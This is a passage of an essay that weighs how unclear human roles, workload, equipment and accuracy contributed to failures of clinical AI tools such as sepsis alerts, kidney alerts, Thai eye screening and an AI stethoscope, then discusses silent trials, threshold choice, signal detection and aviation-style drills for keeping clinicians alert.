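The doctor and the pharmacist each got a warning about the overdose and dismissed it. A robot then collected the tablets, which were delivered to the ward, as an extract on the blog Rough Type describes. The nurse, Brooke Levitt, thought the dose looked large. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016), she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but instead scanned the barcode on the first packet. The scanner confirmed the dose, but it could only compare the tablets with the order, not check whether the order made sense.

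The doctor, pharmacist and nurse had clear formal roles in ordering, approving and giving the drug, and all three were supposed to stop a dangerous dose. But each had some reason to think that a colleague or the computer had already checked it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a related problem called automation complacency, in which people monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones. This could apply to a barcode scanner, which is nearly always right about the one thing it checks.

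In a passage that Longreads quotes, Wachter draws on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every safeguard has holes and harm gets through when the holes line up. Wachter recommends shrinking the holes or adding overlapping layers. But extra layers help less if people relax because of them. If three people each independently catch 90% of wrong doses, 1 wrong dose in 1,000 reaches a patient. If each catches only 60% because they rely on the other two, 64 in 1,000 get through.

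The role most obviously missing that night was someone free to settle a doubt. Levitt was right to be suspicious but had no quick way to get an answer from a person. A rule requiring nurses to phone the pharmacist about any dose above ten tablets might have prevented Garcia's overdose.

But KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) reports that the hospital's own analysis found other causes: an overly complex ordering program, a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor, a busy and distracting pharmacy, and staff who saw so many alerts that they had stopped paying attention to them. The culture may also have discouraged people from questioning authority or the computer. A maximum dose built into the software would have blocked the order whoever was on duty, so the design of the ordering screen probably mattered more than the division of labour. Levitt was still the easiest person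 to blame because she was the last to handle the tablets.

### A kidney alert without a plan

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects about 15% of hospital patients, and staff often miss it because it causes no symptoms. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested whether an automatic alert would help. They randomised 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. For half of them, an alert appeared whenever someone who could order treatment opened the patient's record.

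Before the trial, staff learned how the researchers defined kidney injury and how the alert worked, but the training included no suggested care. The alert linked to a menu of blood tests, urine tests and scans, but gave no advice specific to the patient, such as which of their drugs might be damaging the kidneys. A doctor could silence it for 48 hours by agreeing or disagreeing that the patient had kidney injury, which is a decision about the diagnosis rather than what to do next.

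The alert made almost no difference to patients. Within 14 days, 21.3% of those in the alert group had got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of the others. Doctors noticed the alerts, since they ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with an alert and 34.8% of those without. They also recorded the diagnosis more often for patients with an alert, but they consulted a kidney specialist in about 24% of cases in both groups.

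The results were worse at the two non-teaching hospitals, where 15.6% of patients in the alert group died (59 people), compared with 8.6% in the other group (33 people). At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with the alert, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues looked for differences in what staff did that might explain the deaths, but found none that did, including the extra fluids and the number of other alerts. They suggest that the alert may have distracted staff from more important work, or pushed them to do something unnecessary for fear of a lawsuit. They also warn that the comparison between types of hospital was a secondary one, so it justifies further research but does not prove that the alert killed anyone.

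This is the clearest example of an unstated role. For half of the patients, at least seven people opened the record, and in the alert group each of them saw the alert separately. Nobody was assigned to respond to it, and each person could reasonably assume that someone else would. Nurses and pharmacists, who might have spotted a harmful drug, did not get the alert. The software applied the standard definition to blood tests and was wrong for only 11 patients, because of laboratory errors, so poor accuracy can't explain the failure.

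A competing explanation is that doctors have few proven treatments for kidney injury. If nothing they could do would help much, it would hardly matter who was supposed to do it.

In the first of two later trials, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues restricted the alert to patients taking drugs that might harm their kidneys, which gave doctors a specific decision to make (*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*). Zoler reports in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* that doctors stopped significantly more of these drugs and that one subgroup of patients did better. The more specific alert changed what doctors did, but a benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence that it helped patients.

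In the second trial, published in JAMA in 2024, Aklilu and colleagues had a physician and a pharmacist review each of about 4,000 patients and send the treating doctors individual recommendations. Doctors carried out 34% of the recommendations within a day, compared with 24% of those the team wrote but did not send. Patients whose doctors received the recommendations did no better. Of these patients, 19.8% got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 18.4% of those given usual care. The treating doctors were still free to ignore the advice, and mostly did. But the trial makes it doubtful that the original alert failed only because nobody had told doctors what to do.

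### Eye screening in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses at local clinics photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, and results can take up to ten weeks. Google supplied 11 clinics with an AI system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, as IDx-DR does, and can return a result in under ten minutes. It was over 90% accurate in laboratory tests. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched the nurses use the system and interviewed them.

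The system had learned from high-quality photographs, and its designers had set it to reject unclear ones to avoid mistakes. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. Under the study's rules, patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Some nurses thought the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes, and spent time retaking or editing them. Slow internet connections caused more delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

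The nurses' role was clear here. They followed the rules for rejected photographs, but those rules treated a blurred photograph as a sign of disease and assigned nobody to look at it first.

Nurses might have struggled if given the authority to clear patients. Their skills varied, and most could tell that an eye was abnormal but couldn't judge how severe the disease was. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one told Beede and colleagues. Some also had trouble getting doctors to take their readings seriously, and hoped the AI's results would back them up. Without the doctors' trust, these nurses couldn't have done much with the authority to clear a patient.

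*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected pictures, along with the patient's records, before deciding on a referral. This kept the decision with someone qualified to make it and spared some patients a needless journey. It did not address the lighting or the internet, which better lamps and connections would have improved without changing anyone's role. Beede works for Google, so an independent observer might have found more faults, though the paper describes some openly.

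*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a later, larger study that analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The AI gave its result on the spot, and a retina specialist checked every picture as a safety measure. The AI detected 91.4% of the patients whose sight was in danger, and the specialists detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the others.

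Of 1,000 patients with dangerous disease, the AI would miss 86 and the specialists 152. These figures matter when deciding whether a specialist should be able to cancel the AI's referrals or only add to them. "A specialist checks every picture" could describe either arrangement. A specialist who can cancel referrals will cancel some correct ones. A specialist who can only add referrals will catch some of the AI's misses without creating new ones, though some healthy patients will make an unnecessary trip.

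In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), a comment on the study, Yuan and Lee point out that the workflow for routine use was still undefined. The people who normally read images for the Thai programme are not retina specialists, so they may be less accurate than the study's checkers. Yuan and Lee add that a faster referral doesn't help a patient if there is no specialist to see. Despite the early problems, the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide by February 2025, according to Google.

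### The AI stethoscope

TRICORDER was a British trial of a stethoscope that records the heart's sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds. Software analyses the recording for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and heart valve disease, and sends the result to the doctor's phone. In Britain, more than 70% of people with heart failure are diagnosed only after an emergency hospital admission, although half of them have previously had symptoms or seen someone in primary care.

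The trial included 205 general practices. Ninety-six, with about 700,000 patients, received the stethoscopes, and 109 carried on as usual. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, which was more careful about human roles than most. Local health authorities had agreed a guideline on what to do after a positive result. Each practice got a training session and a summary sheet to put up beside the device, and one clinician per practice was to receive regular reports on how many patients had tested positive and how many of those the practice had referred.

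The protocol let each clinician decide when to use the AI stethoscope. After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Clinicians used it to examine 12,725 patients, under 2% of those registered. The practices with the device detected no more heart failure than the others. Their detection rate was 0.94 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

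News reports in August 2025 were much more favourable because the researchers had first presented a different comparison. Patients examined with the AI stethoscope were 2.3 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients at the other practices, and 3.5 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains the problem with this comparison in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). The trial randomised practices, but doctors chose which patients to examine. The researchers could also link records for only about half of the examined patients, and the comparison patients needed only a face-to-face appointment, not an examination with an ordinary stethoscope.

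Doctors are most likely to use a heart-testing device on patients who seem to have heart problems. Those patients would have had more diagnoses than average even without it, and statistical matching can only remove differences that appear in the records. The stethoscope may well help, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

It also raised many false alarms. Blood tests or scans showed that two-thirds of the people it flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it. That rate may be acceptable for a quick first test in people with symptoms, but it gives a busy doctor a reason not to use the device.

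No one in the practices had the job of making sure that suitable patients got the test. A practice could, for example, have had a nurse take a recording from every patient who came in breathless before the doctor saw them. The researchers did monitor the number of recordings from outside the practices, and planned to step in with interviews or more training if practices averaged fewer than five a month.

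Workload is at least as good an explanation. Kelshiker told Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and did not connect well with patients' electronic records. Assigning the test to a nurse would only move those steps to someone else. In *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, Hinze reports that Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation recommends building the device into the records system and using it on higher-risk patients. The second recommendation partly concerns roles, because it specifies when the doctor should use the device.

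Hinze also describes a smaller study in which trained coordinators, not doctors, used an AI stethoscope on 357 patients aged 50 or over. It detected 12 of the 13 cases of significant valve disease (92.3%), compared with 6 (46.2%) for doctors using an ordinary stethoscope. The AI also produced more false alarms, about 45 compared with 15. Several of the study's authors had worked for the manufacturer. The study suggests the technology can work when somebody has the job of using it, but coordinators in a study have far more time than a doctor in a ten-minute appointment.

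### Bulk denials at Cigna

Insurance companies employ doctors to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. In a joint investigation in 2023, Patrick Rucker of The Capitol Forum and Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica described how the American insurer Cigna handled some of these decisions. Its software, called PxDx, compared the test or procedure on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they didn't match, Cigna sent the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial.

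Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors could submit 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a patient's file. Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, that it applied to routine, low-cost services patients had already received, and that it helped pay doctors faster.

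This case closely fits Crootof and colleagues' "stand-in" role, because the doctor's signature showed that a check existed. But the role was hardly unclear, since everyone knew that the doctor was supposed to decide on medical necessity. According to the reporters, the company arranged the work so that the doctor couldn't make that decision, and it saved money on every denied claim that the patient did not contest. Defining the doctor's role more clearly would not have removed that incentive.

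California responded with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which has been in force since January 2025. The law bars AI tools and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

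California already required a licensed clinician to make such denials, so the list of what the clinician must consider is the more useful part. It comes closer to specifying the human's role than anything in the EU's Article 14, because it states what the human decides and what information to use. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so a review time that short in an insurer's records would give a regulator strong evidence of a violation.

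The law does not set a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, though, and a reviewer could have the file open for three minutes without reading it. Regulators can inspect the software and audit how insurers use it, but much of the law's effect depends on how often they do. The law still lets software approve claims by itself, which makes sense because a wrongly approved claim costs the insurer money but doesn't leave a patient without treatment. It covers only insurers that California regulates, which excludes the many large employers that pay for their workers' care directly under federal law.

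### Two sepsis tools

Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built a sepsis warning system into its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The system recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. The figures below are their results scaled to 1,000 stays.

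| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Epic had reported considerably better accuracy. Doctors had often already noticed the sepsis. Across the study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

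Clear roles could not have helped such a tool much. If a hospital assigned a nurse to answer every alert within 15 minutes, that nurse would visit 181 patients to find 22 with sepsis, and would miss another 44 with sepsis because the tool gave no alert for them. Wong and colleagues measured the score itself and not how staff responded to it, so their study is evidence about its accuracy but not about the effect of roles.

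Duke University Hospital took a different approach with Sepsis Watch, a model trained on data from its own patients and introduced in its emergency department in 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak et al., 2020) describes how the hospital gave the alerts to nurses from its rapid response team instead of to the emergency doctors. A nurse watched the list of patients on a tablet, read the record of anyone at high risk and phoned the doctor in charge. The doctor decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis, and the nurse then tracked whether the patient received the treatment.

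Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied this arrangement for *Repairing Innovation* (2020). They found that the nurses worked out when a doctor would have time to talk, looked in the record for facts that would make the warning more convincing, and found tactful ways to tell doctors what a computer had predicted about their own patients. The hospital had assigned the nurses to call the doctors, but the nurses had to invent most of this themselves.

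McCradden and colleagues cite Elish's research as showing that the effectiveness of Sepsis Watch relied heavily on these nurses. The research makes this very plausible, but Elish and Watkins observed and interviewed staff and did not compare patients' outcomes with and without the nurses. Duke's tool also differed from Epic's in its data, design and years of preparation, so comparing them can't show how much the nurses contributed.

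A trial at the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland gives better evidence, because it used Epic's own model. Tarabichi and colleagues, in Critical Care Medicine in 2022, randomised about 600 emergency patients. For half of them, the warning went to the doctors and also to the department's pharmacists, who could help start antibiotics. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The model therefore did some good in Cleveland, despite performing badly in Michigan. The setting differed, since emergency patients are at an earlier stage than people on a ward. And because the trial compared a warning plus the pharmacists with no warning, it can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of giving it to people who could act on it.

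Epic revised its model in 2022, changed its definition of sepsis onset, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. Kamran and colleagues later tested the original version at Michigan and published their results in NEJM AI in 2024. The model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it fairly well when the researchers counted its predictions over the whole stay, but little better than chance when they counted only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. It had partly been detecting the doctors' suspicions, the circularity that Sokol and colleagues describe in diagnosing sepsis in children.

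### Were unclear roles to blame?

| Case | How clear was the human's role? | What else went wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| UCSF overdose | Clear on paper, but three people shared one check | Confusing units, too many warnings, no maximum dose |
| Kidney alert | Unclear | Few proven treatments |
| Thai eye clinics | Clear, but based on a poor rule | Bad lighting, slow internet |
| AI stethoscope | Clear after a positive result, open before it | Extra steps, poor connection to records, false alarms |
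| Cigna denials | Clear, but reportedly not carried out | Huge volume, and savings from each denial |
| Epic's model in Michigan | Not studied | Poor accuracy |

Only the kidney alert fits the claim that unclear roles caused the failure, and even there the trial by Aklilu and colleagues suggests that clearer advice might not have saved anyone. Poor accuracy was the main problem in Michigan, equipment was a large part of the problem in Thailand, and workload or money explains much of what happened with the stethoscopes and at Cigna. Such failures are not unusual. McCradden and colleagues cite reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did no better than standard care, for various reasons.

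There is more support for the weaker claim that the way a hospital divides the work affects how much good a tool does. In Thailand, the researchers kept the same AI and cameras but changed who looked at rejected pictures, which spared patients needless trips. In Cleveland, patients got antibiotics sooner when pharmacists as well as doctors received the warning. Doctors stopped more of the drugs that can harm the kidneys when alerts were more specific. In each case the change gave a decision to someone with the skill and the means to make it. Writing down who already did what would have achieved much less, and at Cigna it would have achieved nothing.

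The cases are also a biased sample. Journalists and researchers write about overdoses and failed trials, but seldom about hospitals where no patients were harmed even though nobody knew who was meant to answer the alerts. Without data on such hospitals, nobody can work out how much unclear roles raise the risk of harm.

A trial could measure this more directly than the studies above, which mostly compared a tool with no tool. Researchers could give the same sepsis model to 40 hospitals with similar staffing. Half would follow the usual policy that a clinician reviews every alert, while the other half would name the nurse and doctor who respond, set deadlines, and list what each may do. If patients in the second group did not get treatment sooner or survive more often, hospitals would do better to improve the software's accuracy or hire more nurses.

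## What ethicists and cognitive scientists add to validation

A trial across 40 hospitals would come late in the testing of an AI tool. Most testing happens earlier and covers only the software. Developers run the model on old records and count how often it matches the known diagnosis. But in practice a clinician makes the decision after seeing the model's output, and the model's accuracy alone is not enough to predict how good that decision will be. In the experiments on error detection, doctors with an accurate model sometimes did worse than the model, and doctors with a faulty one often followed it.

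Developers usually check that people can use the software. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, point out that this often means a few evaluators comparing the screen with a list of principles, such as ease of navigation. A doctor could find a tool pleasant to use and still accept its mistakes. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke want developers to test tools with the intended users in realistic settings, because some faults come from a mismatch between the design and the people or the place. Such a mismatch led the AI to reject photographs in the Thai eye clinics.

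Cognitive scientists can measure what clinicians do with an AI system's output. Ethicists can help a team decide which results would be good enough and who should have a say in that decision.

### The stages of testing

*A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) divides the testing of medical AI into three stages: exploring existing data, a silent trial, and evaluation in patient care. The table splits the last stage into three and lists some questions each kind of expert might ask.

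| Stage | What happens | An ethicist's questions | A cognitive scientist's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The model runs on old records | Whose records are missing? Which errors matter most? | Would a clinician have had this information at the time? |
| Silent trial | The model runs on current patients, but clinicians don't see the output | When should someone break the silence? | When in the working day would the output arrive? |
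| Early live evaluation | A few clinicians use the tool on real patients | Do the patients know? Who can stop the study? | Do clinicians notice the tool's errors? |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or clinics get the tool | Do patients care about the outcome that the trial measures? | How often did clinicians override the tool, and were they right? |
| Monitoring | The hospital tracks the tool after launch | Is any group of patients worse off? | Are clinicians' habits or skills changing? |

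### A silent trial of a kidney model

In a silent trial, an AI tool runs on live patient data while researchers keep its outputs from those giving care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine drains poorly. It often clears up by itself, but some infants have an obstruction and need surgery. Doctors usually monitor children with hydronephrosis by ultrasound every few months for several years, and sometimes add tests that involve a catheter and a radioactive tracer. The tool estimated the probability of an obstruction from the ultrasound images.

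On a sample of the original records, the model scored 0.90 for discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. In the silent trial it scored 0.50. At the threshold the team had set, it flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed when only 136 were, so doctors who saw its output would have had 387 false alarms.

The team noticed that the new patients were younger and more often had the obstruction on the right. Giving the model each child's age and which kidney the image showed raised the score only to 0.51. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85, and after retraining, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial with 711 kidneys. A test on the old records couldn't have revealed this fault, because the model was trained on images in the same format.

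The researchers also checked whether the model worked equally well for different groups. It detected over 90% of obstructions in every group they could assess, but some groups were tiny. Only six of the 75 obstructed kidneys in the second trial belonged to girls, so the model could have detected all six even if its true detection rate for girls were about 60%. For children with swelling on both sides, the reported 100% is based on a single kidney. To find out whether a tool is fair, a team has to plan for enough patients from each group before the trial starts.

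The trial's measure was also limited because a kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for it, so the model's score shows how well it predicted the surgeons' decisions. If surgeons operated on some children needlessly, predicting those operations would still raise the model's score.

#### The ethics of keeping quiet

Silent trials need less ethical scrutiny than trials that affect care, but they still need some, because researchers use patients' data and the patients get no benefit. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* reports that American ethics boards usually give such studies an expedited review, and it lists checks for bias as a core requirement. Kwong and colleagues reduced the privacy risk by running the software without sending any data over the internet.

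A harder problem arises if the hidden output contradicts the doctors, for example by flagging an infant they are about to discharge. In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney, so a flag gave no information. In the second, it flagged 97% of the obstructed kidneys and 46% of the others, so about one flag in five was correct. A flag was still weak evidence of an obstruction, but the model's all-clear was right about 99% of the time, which could spare some children an invasive test. Keeping the outputs hidden therefore had a drawback by then as well as a benefit. An ethicist can help the team decide beforehand who looks at the hidden outputs, what would justify telling the doctors, and how good the results must be for the silent stage to end.

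### From first use to monitoring

A silent trial can't show how clinicians respond to an AI tool's output, because nobody acts on that output. Early live evaluation examines this, and its main guideline is DECIDE-AI, by Vasey and colleagues. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts helped to develop the guideline, which covers the tool's clinical usefulness, safety, human factors (how people use it) and preparation for larger trials. The review *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers must describe details such as who the intended users are and where the tool will fit into the patient's care.

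DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline, so a study could disclose that clinicians missed all of the tool's errors and still comply with it. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* warns that such guidelines "do not themselves establish methodological quality or clinical effectiveness". It adds that hospitals' own protocols should set out how clinicians resolve disagreements with the AI.

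*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes CONSORT-AI, a guideline under which researchers running randomised trials should report how people interacted with the AI, what skills they needed and what went wrong when it erred. An ethicist might look first at the outcome a trial measures. *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials* describes a collaboration with the investigators of ACCESS, a randomised trial of autonomous AI eye screening for young people with diabetes. In that trial, everyone offered the AI examination on the spot completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. Completion matters because screening can't detect disease in people who aren't examined. But patients care about keeping their sight, which a trial would need many years to measure.

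*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends tracking a model's accuracy after launch, along with its performance in different groups, missing data and how often clinicians override it. Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a fall could mean that the software has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found that the evidence on specific monitoring methods was sparse and varied.

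### Who sets the threshold?

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and that the developers of a model are choosing between two thresholds for raising an alarm.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 90 | 70 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 180 | 45 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 720 | 855 |
| Patients classified correctly | 81% | 92.5% |

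The lower threshold finds 20 more ill patients but also causes 135 more false alarms, or 6.75 for each additional patient found. It is the better choice if missing an ill patient is more than 6.75 times as bad as a false alarm.

We can't tell from any measure of accuracy whether it is. The share of patients classified correctly is greater at the higher threshold, but only because this measure counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. Another common measure, Youden's index, adds the share of ill patients found to the share of healthy patients cleared and subtracts one. It is 0.70 at the lower threshold and 0.65 at the higher one. With nine healthy patients for every ill one, this index counts a missed illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Both measures give the two harms relative weights, and nobody chose those weights for this disease.

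The right rate of false alarms depends on what happens after one. If a false alarm leads to a second blood test, 6.75 of them may be acceptable for each cancer found. If it leads to a catheter and a radioactive tracer in a baby, or if early treatment makes little difference, that rate may be too high. In the hydronephrosis study, a group of clinicians agreed to aim to find 90% of obstructions because they thought missing one would be particularly harmful. This is a reasonable choice, but families go through the extra tests. Kwong and colleagues did give families a questionnaire, which covered priorities such as avoiding invasive tests. The responses showed that families knew little about how doctors would use the model, and the team took this into account when designing the screen. Families' answers about invasive tests could also inform the threshold.

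Ethicists can point out that there is a choice to make, ask for evidence on both kinds of harm, find out what patients think of those harms, and make sure a named person records the reasons for the choice. Without these steps, the threshold is likely to become one of Liu and Liu's "unclaimed decisions". Ethicists have no special authority, however, to declare that 6.75 is acceptable.

#### Embedded ethics

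This help is most useful early, before others build their work around the choice. In *Embedded ethics*, Stuart McLennan, Amelia Fiske and colleagues (2022) propose that ethicists join the development team from the start and work with it regularly, instead of reviewing a finished product. An ethicist who attends the weekly meeting can ask why "obstructed" is defined as "had surgery" while the definition is still easy to change.

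Embedded ethicists may also find it harder to object, because they get to know the team and may depend on the project for their salary. An outside committee is more independent but sees only what the team submits, often too late to change much. Having both seems sensible, with the embedded ethicist free to take concerns to the committee.

The ethicist also needs to see the tool in use. In *The Ethics of Integration*, Yiadom argues that ethical discussion has concentrated on matters such as bias, privacy and algorithm performance, and should also cover how AI fits into clinical work. In the Thai clinics, the rule for blurred photographs raised an ethical problem that nobody could have found by examining the algorithm.

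### What a cognitive scientist tests

**Task analysis** breaks a job into steps and records what a person knows, does and decides at each. It can show that a model solves the wrong problem. Sokol and colleagues describe models that treat a test result as available as soon as someone takes the sample. If a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reports at 9:30, a model tested this way appears to warn doctors 90 minutes earlier than it could on a ward. Tracing a blood sample through the hospital would have revealed the mistake.

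Watching people work can also explain why they ignore a tool. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina (2022) studied radiologists in three departments of an American hospital. In all three, the AI's results often differed from the radiologists' judgements, with no explanation. Only one department's radiologists consistently took account of the results, and they had developed ways of comparing them with their own findings. Field studies tend to be small, though. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, set in a heart and chest intensive care unit, had 14 participants from one institution.

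#### Signal detection

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons why someone might find more cancers. They may have become better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. This ability is called sensitivity in the theory, though in medicine the same word means the share of ill patients that a test detects. Or they may just have become more willing to say "cancer", which is a change in response bias.

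Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, 100 of which show cancer. Alone, the radiologist finds 80 of the cancers and raises 90 false alarms. With AI, the radiologist finds 90 and raises 180. A company could truthfully advertise that its software raised detection from 80% to 90%. The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(share of cancers found) − *z*(share of healthy scans flagged)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Without AI this gives *z*(80%) − *z*(10%) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. With AI it gives *z*(90%) − *z*(20%) = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. The radiologist is no better at telling the two kinds of scan apart, and the hospital could have got the same result by asking for more caution.

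A change in bias may still be worth having. The two thresholds in the earlier example have almost the same *d*′ (2.12 and 2.17), so choosing between them is almost entirely a choice of bias, and the right bias depends on the harms. But a hospital should know whether it is paying for a change in bias or in sensitivity. The distinction also applies to catching AI errors. Telling doctors to be more sceptical changes their bias, whereas telling them which outputs to doubt can raise their sensitivity.

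#### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, spreading them over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

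The experiment didn't involve AI, but an AI tool's errors are also rare targets, and they become rarer as the tool improves. Suppose doctors miss 30% of a tool's errors when one output in ten is wrong, and 60% when one in a hundred is. In 1,000 outputs, the worse tool makes 100 errors and the doctors miss 30, while the better tool makes ten and they miss six. Patients are much safer with the better tool, but the doctors now catch four errors instead of 70. If the tool keeps improving, at some point the hospital could protect more patients by giving those doctors other work.

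#### Thinking aloud and planted errors

In a think-aloud study, clinicians say what they are thinking as they use the tool. Two doctors may both dismiss an alert, one because the patient has just run up the stairs and the other because they dismiss every alert. The hospital's log would show two identical overrides. But talking can slow people down or make them more careful than usual, and much of what an expert sees in a scan is hard to put into words.

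Tests with planted errors measure whether clinicians act on their doubts. The mammography experiment shows that researchers can plant known cases in live work, and airport security software does something similar when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The planted errors should be rare and believable. The test should also measure how often clinicians reject correct outputs, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Clinicians should know that the hospital runs such tests, but not when. They will also want to know whether they could lose their jobs over a poor score, which is one of the questions an ethicist could help a cognitive scientist answer.

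### Lessons from aviation

Airlines have dealt with similar problems for decades. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) brings together eye doctors and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department to ask what medicine could borrow. Automation made flying safer, but pilots who relied on it lost some manual skill and were slower to notice problems. In 2013 the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 trusted the automatic throttle to maintain the plane's speed as they approached San Francisco. They didn't realise that they had put it in a mode that would not control speed, and the plane slowed until it could no longer fly.

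Ong and colleagues make five proposals:

- hospitals should require some practice without AI, and measure how well clinicians perform without it;
- trainees should learn basic skills before they get access to AI;
- the profession should agree on what clinicians need to know about AI;
- clinicians should train in simulations where the AI fails, and have unannounced "surprise breaks" from it in routine work;
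- clinicians should understand a tool's working limits well enough to know when to switch it off.

Pilots in the EU spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, but doctors seldom have their diagnostic accuracy measured after they pass their specialist exams. One exception is Britain's diabetic eye screening programme, which regularly tests the people who grade its photographs. Ong and colleagues point out that without such measurements, a hospital can't tell whether its doctors are losing skill.

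A surprise break from the AI tests what a doctor can do alone. It wouldn't have helped much with a failure like Asiana's, where the automation seemed to be working and the crew didn't check. Simulated AI failures and planted errors come closer to testing whether doctors check. Ong and colleagues also suggest tracking how often clinicians agree with the AI, as a sign of overreliance. But a doctor may be right to agree with an excellent tool 98% of the time, so a hospital needs some cases with known answers to interpret the agreement rate.

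The comparison with flying has limits, some of which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. Patients vary more than planes of the same model, and they take a more active part in their care than passengers do in a flight. Aviation also has central, well-funded safety bodies. An automatic landing system has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use it. Nobody has yet set such clear limits for a language model that will answer almost any question. Ong and colleagues offer proposals rather than results, so hospitals don't yet know whether drills of this kind would help patients.

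### How often anyone does this

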